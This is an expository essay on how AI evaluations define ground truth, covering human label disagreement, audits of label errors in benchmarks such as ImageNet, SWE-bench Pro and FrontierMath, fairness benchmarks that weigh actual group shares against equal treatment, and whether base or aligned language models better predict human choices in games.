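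Correct answers and people's judgments are hard to separate even in a task that sounds like logic. In *natural language inference*, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In formal logic, the second sentence follows only if it is true in every situation where the first is true. When researchers turned inference into a test for machines in the 2000s, they chose a looser definition, that a sentence follows if a typical human reader would infer that it is most likely true. Some linguists wanted a more precise definition that specified how much background knowledge a reader may use. Others thought annotators should draw whatever inferences came naturally. Most later datasets followed the second approach, which is close to a distribution-based definition, but still stored only one answer per item.

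Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether the disagreement was noise. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and asked 50 people to rate each pair with a slider, from definitely not true to definitely true. After removing unreliable raters, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. If people differ only through random mistakes around one true answer, the ratings should form a single bell curve. If they interpret the sentences in different ways, the ratings may have several peaks.

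For each pair, they held back ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could combine several. They then tested which model better predicted the ten ratings. For most pairs, the two did equally well. Where they differed, the model with several curves nearly always predicted better, so the extra peaks had reappeared in other people's ratings. Disagreement also persisted when raters saw more context.

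This is good evidence that the disagreements aren't random slips, but it doesn't show that every group of readers is right. A common misreading also produces a stable peak, just as many people give the same false answer about broken mirrors. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski avoid this problem because their goal is a model that makes the inferences people make, however people arrive at them. Someone who wants to test logical validity could accept all their results and still mark one of the peaks wrong.

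People can also disagree about a picture because it is hard to make out. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 judgments of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, about 51 for each image. The images are only 32 pixels wide, so it can be difficult to tell a cat from a dog. A person who answers "dog" for a blurred cat is wrong about the animal, though the answer may be a reasonable response to the picture.

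They argue that a single label is the best training target only if nobody would choose any other category. To test this, they trained eight kinds of image classifier on either the full distributions of human labels or the usual single labels, and scored both against single correct labels. On CIFAR-10 images that the classifiers hadn't trained on, training with the human distributions raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%. On pictures much less like the training images, where a zebra counted as a horse, for example, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. Log loss fell from 0.7 to 0.5 on the first test and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the second, so the classifiers were also less often confident and wrong.

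The gains in accuracy are modest, but they show that even an evaluator who accepts only one correct answer has a reason to keep people's disagreements in the data. If half of people mistake a cat in an image for a dog, a classifier can learn from their labels that the cat resembles a dog, though the test accepts only "cat".

In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), more than 80% of CIFAR-10 images had an uncertainty score below 0.1, which suggests that the original labels usually represent people's judgments well. But as classifiers improved, their remaining errors tended to be on more uncertain images. Choosing between a single label and a distribution therefore matters more when comparing the best classifiers than when comparing weak ones.

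### Scoring models on disagreement

The Learning With Disagreements competition is a recurring test based on this approach. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions for datasets on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and natural language inference. One task was to predict the distribution of labels for each item, and the other was to predict how each annotator would answer.

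Averaging ratings can hide disagreement between annotators, as an example from the paraphrase dataset shows. Four annotators used a scale from −5 to 5 to rate whether "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" mean the same thing. They answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average of 1.25 suggests mild agreement that the questions match, but two annotators thought they did and two thought they didn't.

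For irony, the organisers scored distributions by Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation. For ratings on a scale, they used Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the ratings are. If an annotator said 5, a prediction of −5 therefore scores much worse than a prediction of 4, whereas under Manhattan distance the two would score the same.

The best system had an average Manhattan distance of 0.422 on the irony dataset, compared with 0.518 for a baseline that gave every item the most frequent distribution in the training data. Predicting individual annotators' labels was harder. The winner got 28.9% of them wrong, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always gave the most common label, and no other team did significantly better than this baseline. The competition's top three systems all predicted individual annotators' labels first and then combined the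 predictions into a distribution. For systems based on large language models, examples of an annotator's earlier answers were much more useful than the annotator's age or gender.

Some of the remaining distance may come from sampling error in the labels rather than from the models. The irony dataset has about five annotators per item. Suppose a model correctly predicts that exactly 30% of a population finds a reply ironic. The share among five people drawn at random from that population will differ from 30% by 17 percentage points on average, so the model would get a Manhattan distance of about 0.35 on that item even though its prediction is right. There would be no such error on items where everyone agrees. An evaluator who treats five labels as a reference distribution is therefore partly testing whether a model can predict which people happened to annotate the item.

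The test also used only annotators whose earlier labels were in the training data. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore didn't measure whether systems can predict new annotators' labels, which an evaluator would need to generalise from a few annotators to a population.

### The case for correcting labels

Other researchers look for labels that are simply wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. Checking every item by hand was impractical, so they used a method called *confident learning* to find suspicious ones. A classifier predicts labels for items it didn't see in training. The method compares these predictions with the stored labels to estimate how many stored labels are wrong. It then flags that many items, starting with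 those for which the classifier's predictions most strongly favor another label.

Five crowd workers then checked each flagged item, except in the largest datasets, where they checked only a sample. They said whether they saw the stored label, the classifier's suggestion, both or neither. The researchers counted the stored label as an error if fewer than three workers accepted it. On average, 51% of the flagged items were errors by this criterion, which put the error rate across the ten datasets at 3.3% or more. The rate ranged from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw, a set of sketches.

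The errors include several different things, as three of the datasets show:

| Dataset | Counted as errors | Majority chose another label | Majority saw both | Majority saw neither | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 2,916 | 1,428 | 597 | 293 | 598 |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | 54 | 18 | 0 | 4 | 32 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 725 | 173 | – | – | 552 |

Fewer than half of the ImageNet errors had a clear replacement label. In 597 cases, the stored label was correct, but the picture also showed something else. The five workers reached no majority in about three quarters of the film review cases, and Plank would probably call many of those label variation. The 3.3% is therefore better understood as the share of items whose stored label lacked majority support than as the share whose stored label was false.

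Who did the correcting also matters. The researchers replaced one group's labels with the majority view of five other people, and they concede that even a unanimous correction is sometimes wrong. They calculated corrected accuracy without the items that didn't have exactly one agreed label, which had no true answer to score against. An evaluator interested in people's judgments would have kept those items in particular.

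Correcting the labels didn't change the ranking of models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. But on the mislabelled items, larger models tended to reproduce the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, and they scored lower once the labels were corrected. On ImageNet, a smaller model would overtake a larger one if the share of mislabelled items rose by 6%. The larger models had apparently learned the annotators' systematic mistakes, much as large language models learned popular misconceptions from text.

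In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned questions from fifteen older benchmarks because real failures can go unnoticed once models score about 95%. At that point, researchers tend to blame the remaining failures on bad labels and move to a harder test. Vendrow and colleagues gave the questions to several leading language models and inspected every question on which at least one model was marked wrong. They corrected wrong labels and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise faulty.

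Wrong answers were a small part of the problem. In the fourteen benchmarks without pictures, the researchers removed 310 of 3,062 questions and corrected the answers to only 26. One question with a wrong answer says that someone has 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are. The stored answer was 2. In the benchmark of questions about photographs, the researchers removed 352 of 600 questions, including one that asks whether a baby is wearing socks when the photograph doesn't show this. Some of the models' failures were still genuine, since on most of the cleaned benchmarks, no model tested in January 2025 answered every question correctly.

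Removing ambiguous questions makes a perfect score possible, which a test of reliability needs. But the test then no longer measures how models handle ambiguity, even though users often ask ambiguous questions. The method also misses any question for which every model gives the same wrong answer as the benchmark, so Vendrow and colleagues describe their error counts as a lower bound.

If auditors check only the items that a model was marked wrong on, their corrections can raise its score but never lower it. Using several models to choose which items to check reduces this bias, because a model can then lose marks on an item that was checked because of another model's answer. It doesn't help with mistakes that all the models share.

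### Audits of harder tests

Labels can be wrong even when experts write them and a computer does the grading. SWE-bench Pro tests whether models can make changes to real software projects. Its tasks come from changes programmers had already made, and a model solves a task if its code passes a set of tests. On the 731 public tasks, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken.

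An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then examined each one in its original code repository, running tests and studying failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of all tasks. Five experienced software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of all tasks. They were more likely than the agents to report tests that checked too little to catch incomplete work. The auditors also found misleading or incomplete instructions and tests that were too strict.

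An overly strict test penalises correct code for differing from what one programmer happened to write. OpenAI explains that programmers often write tests to check a specific change, not to define what any good solution must do. Such a test takes one actual instance as the standard, so a model can fail it while fully meeting the ideal of doing the task. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about a separate audit of the whole set, complains that some tests require the original code's exact class names, and so measure a model's ability "to read maintainers' minds".

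That audit put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because a task whose tests check too little is broken by OpenAI's criteria but still solvable. But the engineers and agents in OpenAI's own audit differed on dozens of tasks despite using the same criteria, so "broken" is itself a label that people disagree about. OpenAI also has an interest in the result, since its models are scored on the test, though some of the flaws it reported had made models look better than they were.

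OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to fix flawed tasks in an older benchmark. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it abandoned Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI has now retracted that recommendation.

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a further human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported errors in 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. According to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, all models' scores rose but their ranking stayed broadly the same.

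Epoch could repair most of the faulty problems, while Vendrow and colleagues had to remove most of theirs, probably because a well-posed mathematics problem has an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. *Position* (2026) describes every ground truth in its full title as "a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth". That description fits the hate speech labels much better than the answers to mathematics problems. People construct the problems and decide what form an answer should take, but a mathematician who finds a mistake in a proof can show that the stored answer is wrong without surveying other mathematicians.

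### Telling variation from error

The two approaches can give very different results on the same data, as they do for CIFAR-10. Northcutt and colleagues found 54 errors in its 10,000 test images, or about 0.5%. Measured by the distribution of human labels, nearly a fifth of the images have noticeable uncertainty. The figures are compatible because the first counts stored labels that most people reject, while the second includes images whose stored label most people accept but a substantial minority doesn't.

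Collecting more labels per item helps separate slips from real differences in judgment. If one person in fifty labels a clear picture of a truck as a frog, that label is probably a slip. An evaluator should discard it even when studying people's judgments, because it doesn't record what that person thinks. If twenty in fifty give the same unexpected answer, it almost certainly isn't an accident, but more labels can't show whether those twenty have a different view or share a mistake.

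Asking annotators to explain their labels helps distinguish errors from real differences in judgment. For VariErr, one of the datasets in the 2025 competition, four annotators labeled 500 sentence pairs and explained each label, producing 1,933 explanations. In a second round, they judged whether each label and its explanation were valid, producing 7,732 judgments. A label is probably an error if its explanation fails this check, but if two different labels both have explanations that pass, the annotators probably just judged the pair differently.

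For example, two annotators thought that "I agree with what you said" follows from "yeah i can believe that", and two thought that it might or might not be true. Both answers can be defended, unlike the answer of 2 bags of cookies. People often say that they can believe something to show that they agree with it, but they can also find a claim believable without endorsing it.

The competition used only the first round of VariErr, so its reference distribution includes any labels that the annotators would have rejected in the second round. A model that reproduced that distribution perfectly would also reproduce those mistakes.

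The second round also has limits, because the judges were the same four people who wrote the explanations. If they shared a misconception, they would find each other's reasons convincing. When a question has a factual answer, an evaluator needs evidence from outside the group, such as a proof, a better photograph or the result of running the code.

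## Should a model report unequal outcomes or apply equal treatment?

Suppose that 30% of a country's chief executives are women, and someone there asks an image generator for 100 pictures of a chief executive. An evaluator could expect 30 of the pictures to show women, to match the actual share, or 50, to show equal numbers of women and men. A generator that meets one target misses the other by 20 percentage points.

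The actual share of each group is a reference distribution that a model's pictures can be compared with, while equal numbers are a standard the pictures should meet. This standard applies to the whole set of pictures, so no single portrait can violate it, unlike the requirement that an answer be true, which applies to each answer.

Many evaluators measure models against actual shares. *INFELM* (2025) compares generated pictures with a ground truth that can come from official US statistics. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) compares the share of women in each of 365 US occupations with their share in a model's pictures of that occupation. On average, the models drew too few women relative to the workforce. The study also describes a model as reducing bias when it draws a smaller majority than the workforce has, as Stable Diffusion models often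 did for occupations in which most workers are women. A smaller majority can be closer to equal numbers, but it is further from the actual share.

Real image generators often match neither the actual share of women nor equal numbers. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) found that two models drew chief executives only as men, and a third drew them as men 98% of the time. In the example above, a model that drew only men would be 30 percentage points from the actual share and 50 from equal numbers. DALL-E made the opposite error with pilots. It drew women in 73% of the pictures, more than half, although only 5.8% of pilots are women.

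Choosing between the actual share and an equal split hardly matters when the actual share is close to half. Women make up 48% of US scientists, but the Stable Diffusion models in *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) drew women in only 1% to 18% of their pictures of scientists. The two targets are also nearly the same for prompts such as "a human being", because about half of all people are women. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) found that Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew mostly women for such prompts, while GPT Image 1.5 drew mostly men, except for "someone", where it drew mostly women.

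The results also depend on how many people the prompt asks for. In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026), GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4 showed a more even balance of women and men when asked for a team than when asked for one engineer. A model that draws the most likely kind of engineer every time will draw only men if men are the majority, but a picture of a team can include both. An evaluator who tested only one kind of prompt could misjudge the model.

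### When a range of people is wrong

In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people, three weeks after launching it. Users had found that it drew Black Vikings and Asian Nazis without being asked to. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke". Raghavan (2024), writing for Google in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people for prompts such as football players. The tuning failed to account for prompts that clearly shouldn't produce a range, such as those about particular historical settings.

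Google therefore wanted variety in some pictures and accuracy in others. Its examples don't show which should apply to pictures of chief executives, a job that isn't tied to a particular historical setting but is known to have unequal numbers of men and women.

Asking an image model for diversity doesn't reliably produce equal numbers. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) tested five image models on five roles, including chief executive, using both neutral prompts and prompts that encouraged diversity. With the diversity prompts, some models drew a wider range of people, some hardly changed, and others overcorrected until the people were unrealistically uniform.

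Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-or-Fair*, show that accuracy and an even spread can also conflict in answers to questions. They collected 19 US statistics, such as crime rates and life expectancy, and asked models which group had the highest or lowest value. They measured accuracy, a, and how evenly the model's answers were spread over the k possible groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest possible evenness at a given accuracy is

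−[(1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1)) + a log a] / log k

A model that is always right has an evenness of 0, because it must name the same group every time it is asked the same question. With two groups, a model that is right 90% of the time can have an evenness of at most 0.47.

This limit applies when an evaluator calculates both scores on the same questions. Huang and colleagues also wrote questions about individuals, such as one where a security guard must judge which of four people is least likely to have shoplifted. For these questions they want a model to favour no group, because a group's crime rate is weak evidence about one person. A model could meet both aims by giving the statistics when asked about groups and favouring none when asked about individuals.

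### What the data are supposed to measure

When a model helps to decide who gets a job or a college place, a further question is whether the data capture the qualities that the decision should depend on. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) illustrates this problem with college admissions. A college may want students with grit, meaning perseverance towards a goal, but it cannot observe grit directly and has to rely on something like a survey score.

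The researchers call the qualities that should matter the *construct space*, the measurements the *observed space*, and the results the *decision space*. Applicants with similar true qualities are close together in the construct space. A procedure f is fair if it gives them similar decisions:

if d(x, y) ≤ ε, then d′(f(x), f(y)) ≤ ε′

Here d is the distance between two applicants x and y in the construct space, d′ is the distance between the decisions about them, and ε and ε′ are small thresholds.

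Nobody can check directly whether a model is fair without seeing the construct space, which contains people's true qualities, so a claim of fairness depends on an assumption. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements closely reflect the true qualities. Another, "we're all equal", is that groups such as races or social classes are alike in their true qualities, so any large difference between them in the data must be a distortion.

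Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, and a college uses test scores to admit 40 from one group and 20 from the other. If the scores are accurate, those are the right numbers, and admitting 30 from each group would replace ten stronger applicants with ten weaker ones. But if the groups are equally able and the test understates one group's ability, the original numbers are wrong, and admitting 30 from each corrects them.

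Friedler and colleagues prove more general versions of both results. If the data describe people accurately, treating people with similar records similarly is fair, and equalizing results across groups is unfair. If the groups are alike but the data distort them, equalizing results avoids discrimination, while treating similar records similarly carries the distortion into the decisions. Even with accurate data, a procedure that makes yes-or-no decisions can't meet the definition of fairness for everyone, because two nearly identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of the pass mark.

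Both assumptions could also be false. Groups might differ somewhat in the relevant quality, while the test exaggerates the difference. This seems at least as plausible as the two extremes. In that case, equalizing the results would disadvantage the group that is stronger on average, and relying on the test would disadvantage the other group.

Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admissions test, worked differently for African American students. This gives reason to doubt that the scores reflect ability equally well for every group, but it doesn't show that the groups are equally able. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) emphasizes that the construct space in their framework is unknowable. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) points out that even the recorded "ground truth" may not match that space. A model can therefore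 predict the records accurately and still reproduce any distortion in them.

"We're all equal" can also express a value rather than a factual belief. Someone may accept that groups differ in academic achievement but think a college should disregard the difference because it comes from the quality of their schools. Friedler and colleagues treat the two interpretations alike because they have the same mathematical consequences. The distinction matters to an evaluator, however, because evidence that groups differ in the relevant quality would refute the factual belief but not the view that the college should treat them as equal.

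The share of women among chief executives describes who has the job, and someone can accept the figure without believing that it shows who is suited to the job. A model can therefore report unequal outcomes accurately and still apply equal treatment when it makes a decision. To test whether it does both, an evaluator has to make clear whether each question calls for a report or a decision.

### Tests that reward ignoring groups

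Many fairness benchmarks don't specify whether a model's answers should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found this ambiguity in more than half. For example, some ask a model to complete "The woman worked as". A request for a picture of a chief executive is unclear in the same way. Wang, Phan and colleagues also classified 32 of the benchmarks as "difference unaware", meaning that they treat any difference between groups in a model's answers as a fault. A model could get a perfect score on these by ignoring group membership.

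Only three of the 37 benchmarks both specified the task and required a model to recognize differences. These three tested value judgments, such as whether an insult does more harm to one group than to another, but not knowledge of facts, such as which groups are underrepresented in an occupation.

Wang and colleagues built eight benchmarks. Four are descriptive, with answers based on facts, and four are normative, with answers based on stated values.

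| Subject | Kind | What the questions ask |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Descriptive | Which of two countries has a higher share of a religion's followers |
| Occupation | Descriptive | Which group is overrepresented in an occupation |
| Law | Descriptive | When US law allows different treatment of groups |
| Asylum | Descriptive | Which religious group could more reasonably claim asylum in the US |
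| Assumptions | Normative | Which of two assumptions about people is more harmful |
| Offensive phrases | Normative | Which of two phrases is more harmful |
| Affirmative action | Normative | Whether a group needs more representation in an occupation |
| Cultural appropriation | Normative | Who should avoid a cultural practice, such as wearing a war bonnet |

Each benchmark has 1,000 questions to which the right answer names one group and 1,000 to which the right answer is that there is no relevant difference. Let A be the number of times a model names the correct group in the first set, N the number of questions it answers in that set, and F the number of times it wrongly names a group in the second set. The two measures are

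difference awareness = A / N

contextual awareness = A / (A + F)

A model that correctly names the group in 600 of 1,000 questions where a real difference exists, and wrongly names one in 200 questions where none does, has a difference awareness of 0.6 and a contextual awareness of 0.75. A model that always names the correct group when there is a difference, but also names one whenever there isn't, has a difference awareness of 1 and a contextual awareness of only 0.5. Random guessing gives a third on both measures.

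The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored between 0.95 and 1 on earlier fairness tests, but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models generally had better contextual awareness, but their difference awareness was no higher.

When Wang and colleagues gave three of the larger models four prompts meant to reduce bias, difference awareness scores fell in nearly every case. For example, a model's answer could change from the correct one, that women were overrepresented in an occupation, to the claim that neither sex was. Questions about asylum were an exception, perhaps because the prompts made models less likely to deny asylum to both groups. Prompts to recognize differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness, so the models also found differences where there were none.

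The descriptive results are easier to interpret than the normative ones. A model that denies that women are overrepresented in an occupation has made a factual mistake, whatever its instructions. But a model that answers that there is no need for more Black management analysts loses marks on the affirmative action benchmark because its answer conflicts with the benchmark's values, even if it can correctly identify that Black people are underrepresented. One of the prompts also stated that considering protected characteristics was illegal, so a model could lose marks by following it. Wang and colleagues accept that people may reject their values, and advise evaluators to choose the benchmarks that suit their purpose and generally not to average the scores.

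When a request leaves the task unclear, they recommend letting the user decide. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor", and a translation program can offer both. An image generator could offer a choice between a typical set of chief executives and an evenly balanced one.

### Who is likely, and who should be chosen?

Wang and colleagues used different questions for facts and values, so their results don't show whether a model changes its answer about the same case when the task changes. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* introduces the Normative-Descriptive Calibration Benchmark, which tests this with 697 pairs of candidates. "Calibration" here refers to whether a model distinguishes predicting an outcome from deciding one, not to probabilities.

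The two candidates in each pair have identical qualifications but differ in race and often in gender, social class or age. One belongs to a historically privileged group, usually White men, and the other to a marginalized one. The scenarios cover hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. The researchers asked each model what was likely to happen to the candidates and what should happen, repeating each question three times. Another model then classified each answer as treating the candidates equally or favouring one of them.

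The benchmark has three measures:

- The *normative engagement rate* (NER) is the share of decisions that treat the candidates equally.
- The *normative leakage rate* (NLR) is the share of predictions that treat them equally.
- *Normative-descriptive separation* (NDS) is NER − NLR.

A model that always predicts unequal outcomes and always decides equally has a separation of 1. A model that gives equal answers to both questions, or unequal answers to both, has a separation of 0. In criminal justice, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the candidates equally in all its decisions but in only 5% of its predictions, so its separation was +0.95.

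The table gives each model's average separation over the six subjects. In 255 scenarios, including all those about hiring and housing, the decision prompt ended with an instruction to select one candidate. The researchers also ran the test without this instruction, and the last two columns show how often the models still treated the candidates equally in those 255 scenarios.

| Model | Separation | Separation without the instruction | Equal decisions with the instruction | Equal decisions without it |
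|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.55 | +0.72 | 41% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.52 | +0.76 | 22% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | +0.43 | +0.67 | 4% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.42 | +0.57 | 33% | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.06 | +0.13 | 50% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.14 | +0.02 | 53% | 100% |

The confidence intervals for the two Claude models overlap, so their order means little. The gap between them and GPT-5.5 is much larger and harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 treats people less equally. When GPT-5.5 wasn't instructed to select one candidate, it treated the candidates equally in every decision across those 255 scenarios. Its separation was near zero because it also predicted equal outcomes almost every time.

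### Does the benchmark measure what it claims to?

The instruction to select one candidate explains GPT-5.5's negative score. In hiring, GPT-5.5 predicted equal outcomes for all 150 pairs. When told to select one candidate from each pair, it did so for 66 pairs, which produced a separation of −0.44. If it had never selected anyone, it would have scored 0. The prediction prompts didn't include the instruction, so the two prompts differed in more than whether they asked for a prediction or a decision. The results without the instruction are therefore the better comparison.

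The order of the candidates also affected the decisions. The main test always listed the privileged candidate first. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose between job candidates in that order, it seemed to favour the privileged one, scoring +0.68 on a scale where +1 means that every unequal decision favours that candidate. With the marginalized candidate listed first, the score changed to −0.91. The model's preference for the first candidate was therefore about 0.80 (half the difference between the scores), and its preference for the marginalized candidate was much smaller, about 0.11 (from the average of the scores). All six models preferred the first candidate when they had to choose.

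Separation was less sensitive to order. Reversing the order of the candidates changed the average by at most 0.15 and left the models' ranking the same. Each question was asked only once in the reversed test, so some of the change may be random.

Wording had a larger effect. With a simplified prompt, tested on 20 scenarios per subject, Claude Opus 4.6's separation was +0.83, compared with +0.52 in the main test. Removing the word "should" made little difference, perhaps because the prompt still described the model as the sole decision maker. Removing "likely" from the prediction question lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score to +0.55 and moved it from first place to third. GPT-OSS 120B fell from +0.51 to +0.06. The researchers therefore recommend comparing models only with a fixed prompt and not treating the scores as absolute.

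Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote every scenario in the test, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers, and the two highest-scoring models were also Claude models. There is good evidence that the judge didn't cause their lead. One of the researchers labelled 720 answers without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 98.8% of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agreed on 99.2%. The researcher knew the study's hypotheses, but comparing two outcomes leaves little room for interpretation. These checks don't test whether scenarios written by a Claude model are easier for other Claude models, which would require scenarios written by a different model.

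A more basic problem is that the benchmark doesn't check whether the predictions are true. In one scenario, two defendants have admitted loitering, and the probation department recommends the same fine and community service for both. If courts followed such a recommendation for 80% of White defendants and 70% of Black defendants, the recommended sentence would still be the most likely one for each defendant, despite the real disparity. A model that predicted it for both would be right, but the benchmark would count its answer as leakage and lower its separation.

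A high score could therefore come from exaggerating disparities. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted unequal outcomes for 98% of the pairs in customer service, and no outside data show whether that is realistic. In education, when it predicted unequal outcomes, it usually expected the marginalized candidate to do better. The researchers acknowledge that their measure ignores both the accuracy and the direction of such predictions. Without a reference distribution, the test can show that a model answers the two questions differently, but not that its predictions are accurate.

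Evaluators also disagree about whether predictions about individuals should differ by group. Huang and colleagues want the security guard to favour no group when judging who is likely to have shoplifted, while this benchmark treats an equal prediction as a sign that the model has confused predicting with deciding. A model that refuses to predict from race or gender could therefore do well on Huang and colleagues' test and badly on this benchmark.

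### Is equal treatment the right standard?

The benchmark's standard for decisions is equal treatment for equally qualified people. It follows audit studies, in which researchers send employers matched applications, and US law against treating people differently because of characteristics such as race. The benchmark's developers concede that this standard is contested. Supporters of affirmative action may hold that an employer should choose the marginalized candidate when two are equally qualified. John Rawls's difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged most, could support the same choice. Such disagreements are part of non-ideal theory, the study of what justice requires in a society that is not yet just.

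The researchers argue that separation is meaningful on either view because it doesn't depend on which candidate a model favours. But it isn't neutral between the views, because only equal decisions raise it. Suppose a model always predicts that employers will choose the privileged candidate, but always chooses the marginalized one itself. It distinguishes prediction from decision perfectly and follows the affirmative-action standard, yet its separation is 0, the same as for a model that predicts and chooses the privileged candidate every time.

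The researchers' introductory example has this problem. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that a White candidate would get a job interview, citing documented discrimination, but chose the other candidate when asked to decide. GPT-5.5 treated the candidates equally in both answers. The researchers use this example to show that only Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict, but both models' answers contribute 0 to separation. The researchers report such reversals separately, and an evaluator who favours affirmative action would need to consider them along with the main score.

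When candidates have identical qualifications, which standard is right depends partly on how accurately those qualifications reflect ability. If a test understates the ability of marginalized candidates, one who gets the same score as a privileged candidate is probably more able, and choosing the marginalized candidate would be fair by Friedler and colleagues' definition. If the test is accurate, the two are equally able, and preferring either one needs another justification, such as correcting past discrimination. Matching test scores and years of experience can't show whether those measurements are accurate, so an evaluator would also need evidence about how well each one works for each group.

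## Should a model be measured against correct behaviour or human behaviour?

The right standard depends on whether the model has to act like people or do a job for them. A researcher who uses a model in place of survey respondents needs it to answer as those people would, mistakes included, so its answers should be compared with a reference distribution of people's answers. A model used to check an argument should be measured against a standard of good reasoning, because the user needs the right verdict even if most people would get it wrong.

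Researchers who use models as stand-ins for people mostly choose aligned models, which developers have trained further to be useful assistants. These are easier to obtain and prompt than base models, which have learned only to predict text, but several large comparisons from 2026 suggest that aligned models are worse at predicting people.

### Predicting people's choices in games

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* compares how well base models and aligned models predict 10,050 decisions that people made in four kinds of repeated game. It uses 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and an aligned model from the same developer. In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round. In persuasion, a seller who knows a product's quality sends messages to a buyer over 20 rounds. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller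 haggle over a price. Matrix games, the fourth kind, include the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

The researchers gave each model the rules, the participant's role and the game up to the point of a real decision. They didn't let the model write an answer. They read off the probabilities it gave to the possible next words and calculated, for a choice between accepting and rejecting,

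predicted chance of accepting = p(accept) / [p(accept) + p(reject)]

They then correlated these predictions with what the participants did, coding each acceptance as 1 and each refusal as 0. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison. For contrast, they ran the same test on games that people play only once and on choices between lotteries, correlating the predictions with the share of people who made each choice.

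| Setting | Human data | Base model wins | Aligned model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 decisions | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 decisions | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 decisions | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 decisions | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | about 93,000 decisions in 2,416 games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 1,001 problems, about 30 people each | 28 | 62 |

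Base models won 213 to 22 in the repeated games, but two filters make this lead look larger. One dropped a pair if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the words for the possible decisions, because the calculation is then unreliable. The other dropped a pair if both models' correlations were below 0.3. Only 235 of the 480 comparisons remained. Without the filters, base models won 380 to 100, a ratio of 3.8:1 instead of 9.7:1. The correlation filter is more questionable because it selects pairs by their results. It keeps a pair only if at least one model predicts people's decisions fairly well, and that was usually the base model. Base models still won the majority at every threshold the researchers tried.

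The winners' predictions were not very accurate. No model reached a correlation of 0.5 in bargaining, persuasion or negotiation, though even a perfect forecaster would fall short of 1, because a person facing the same offer twice may choose differently. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the overall level of the predictions is right. A model that predicted a 10% chance of acceptance for offers that 80% of people accept, and 20% for offers that 90% accept, would correlate with people's choices as strongly as a model with the right percentages. A base model can therefore win without being close to the reference distribution.

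The result doesn't seem to depend on how the researchers worded the prompts. Base models still won by about five to one when both models in a pair received plain text, and when both received the chat format that only the aligned model had trained on. Base models also won 105 to 3 in bargaining and negotiation when the researchers told the models to predict what a participant had decided, which suggests that the aligned models weren't losing just because they answered for themselves.

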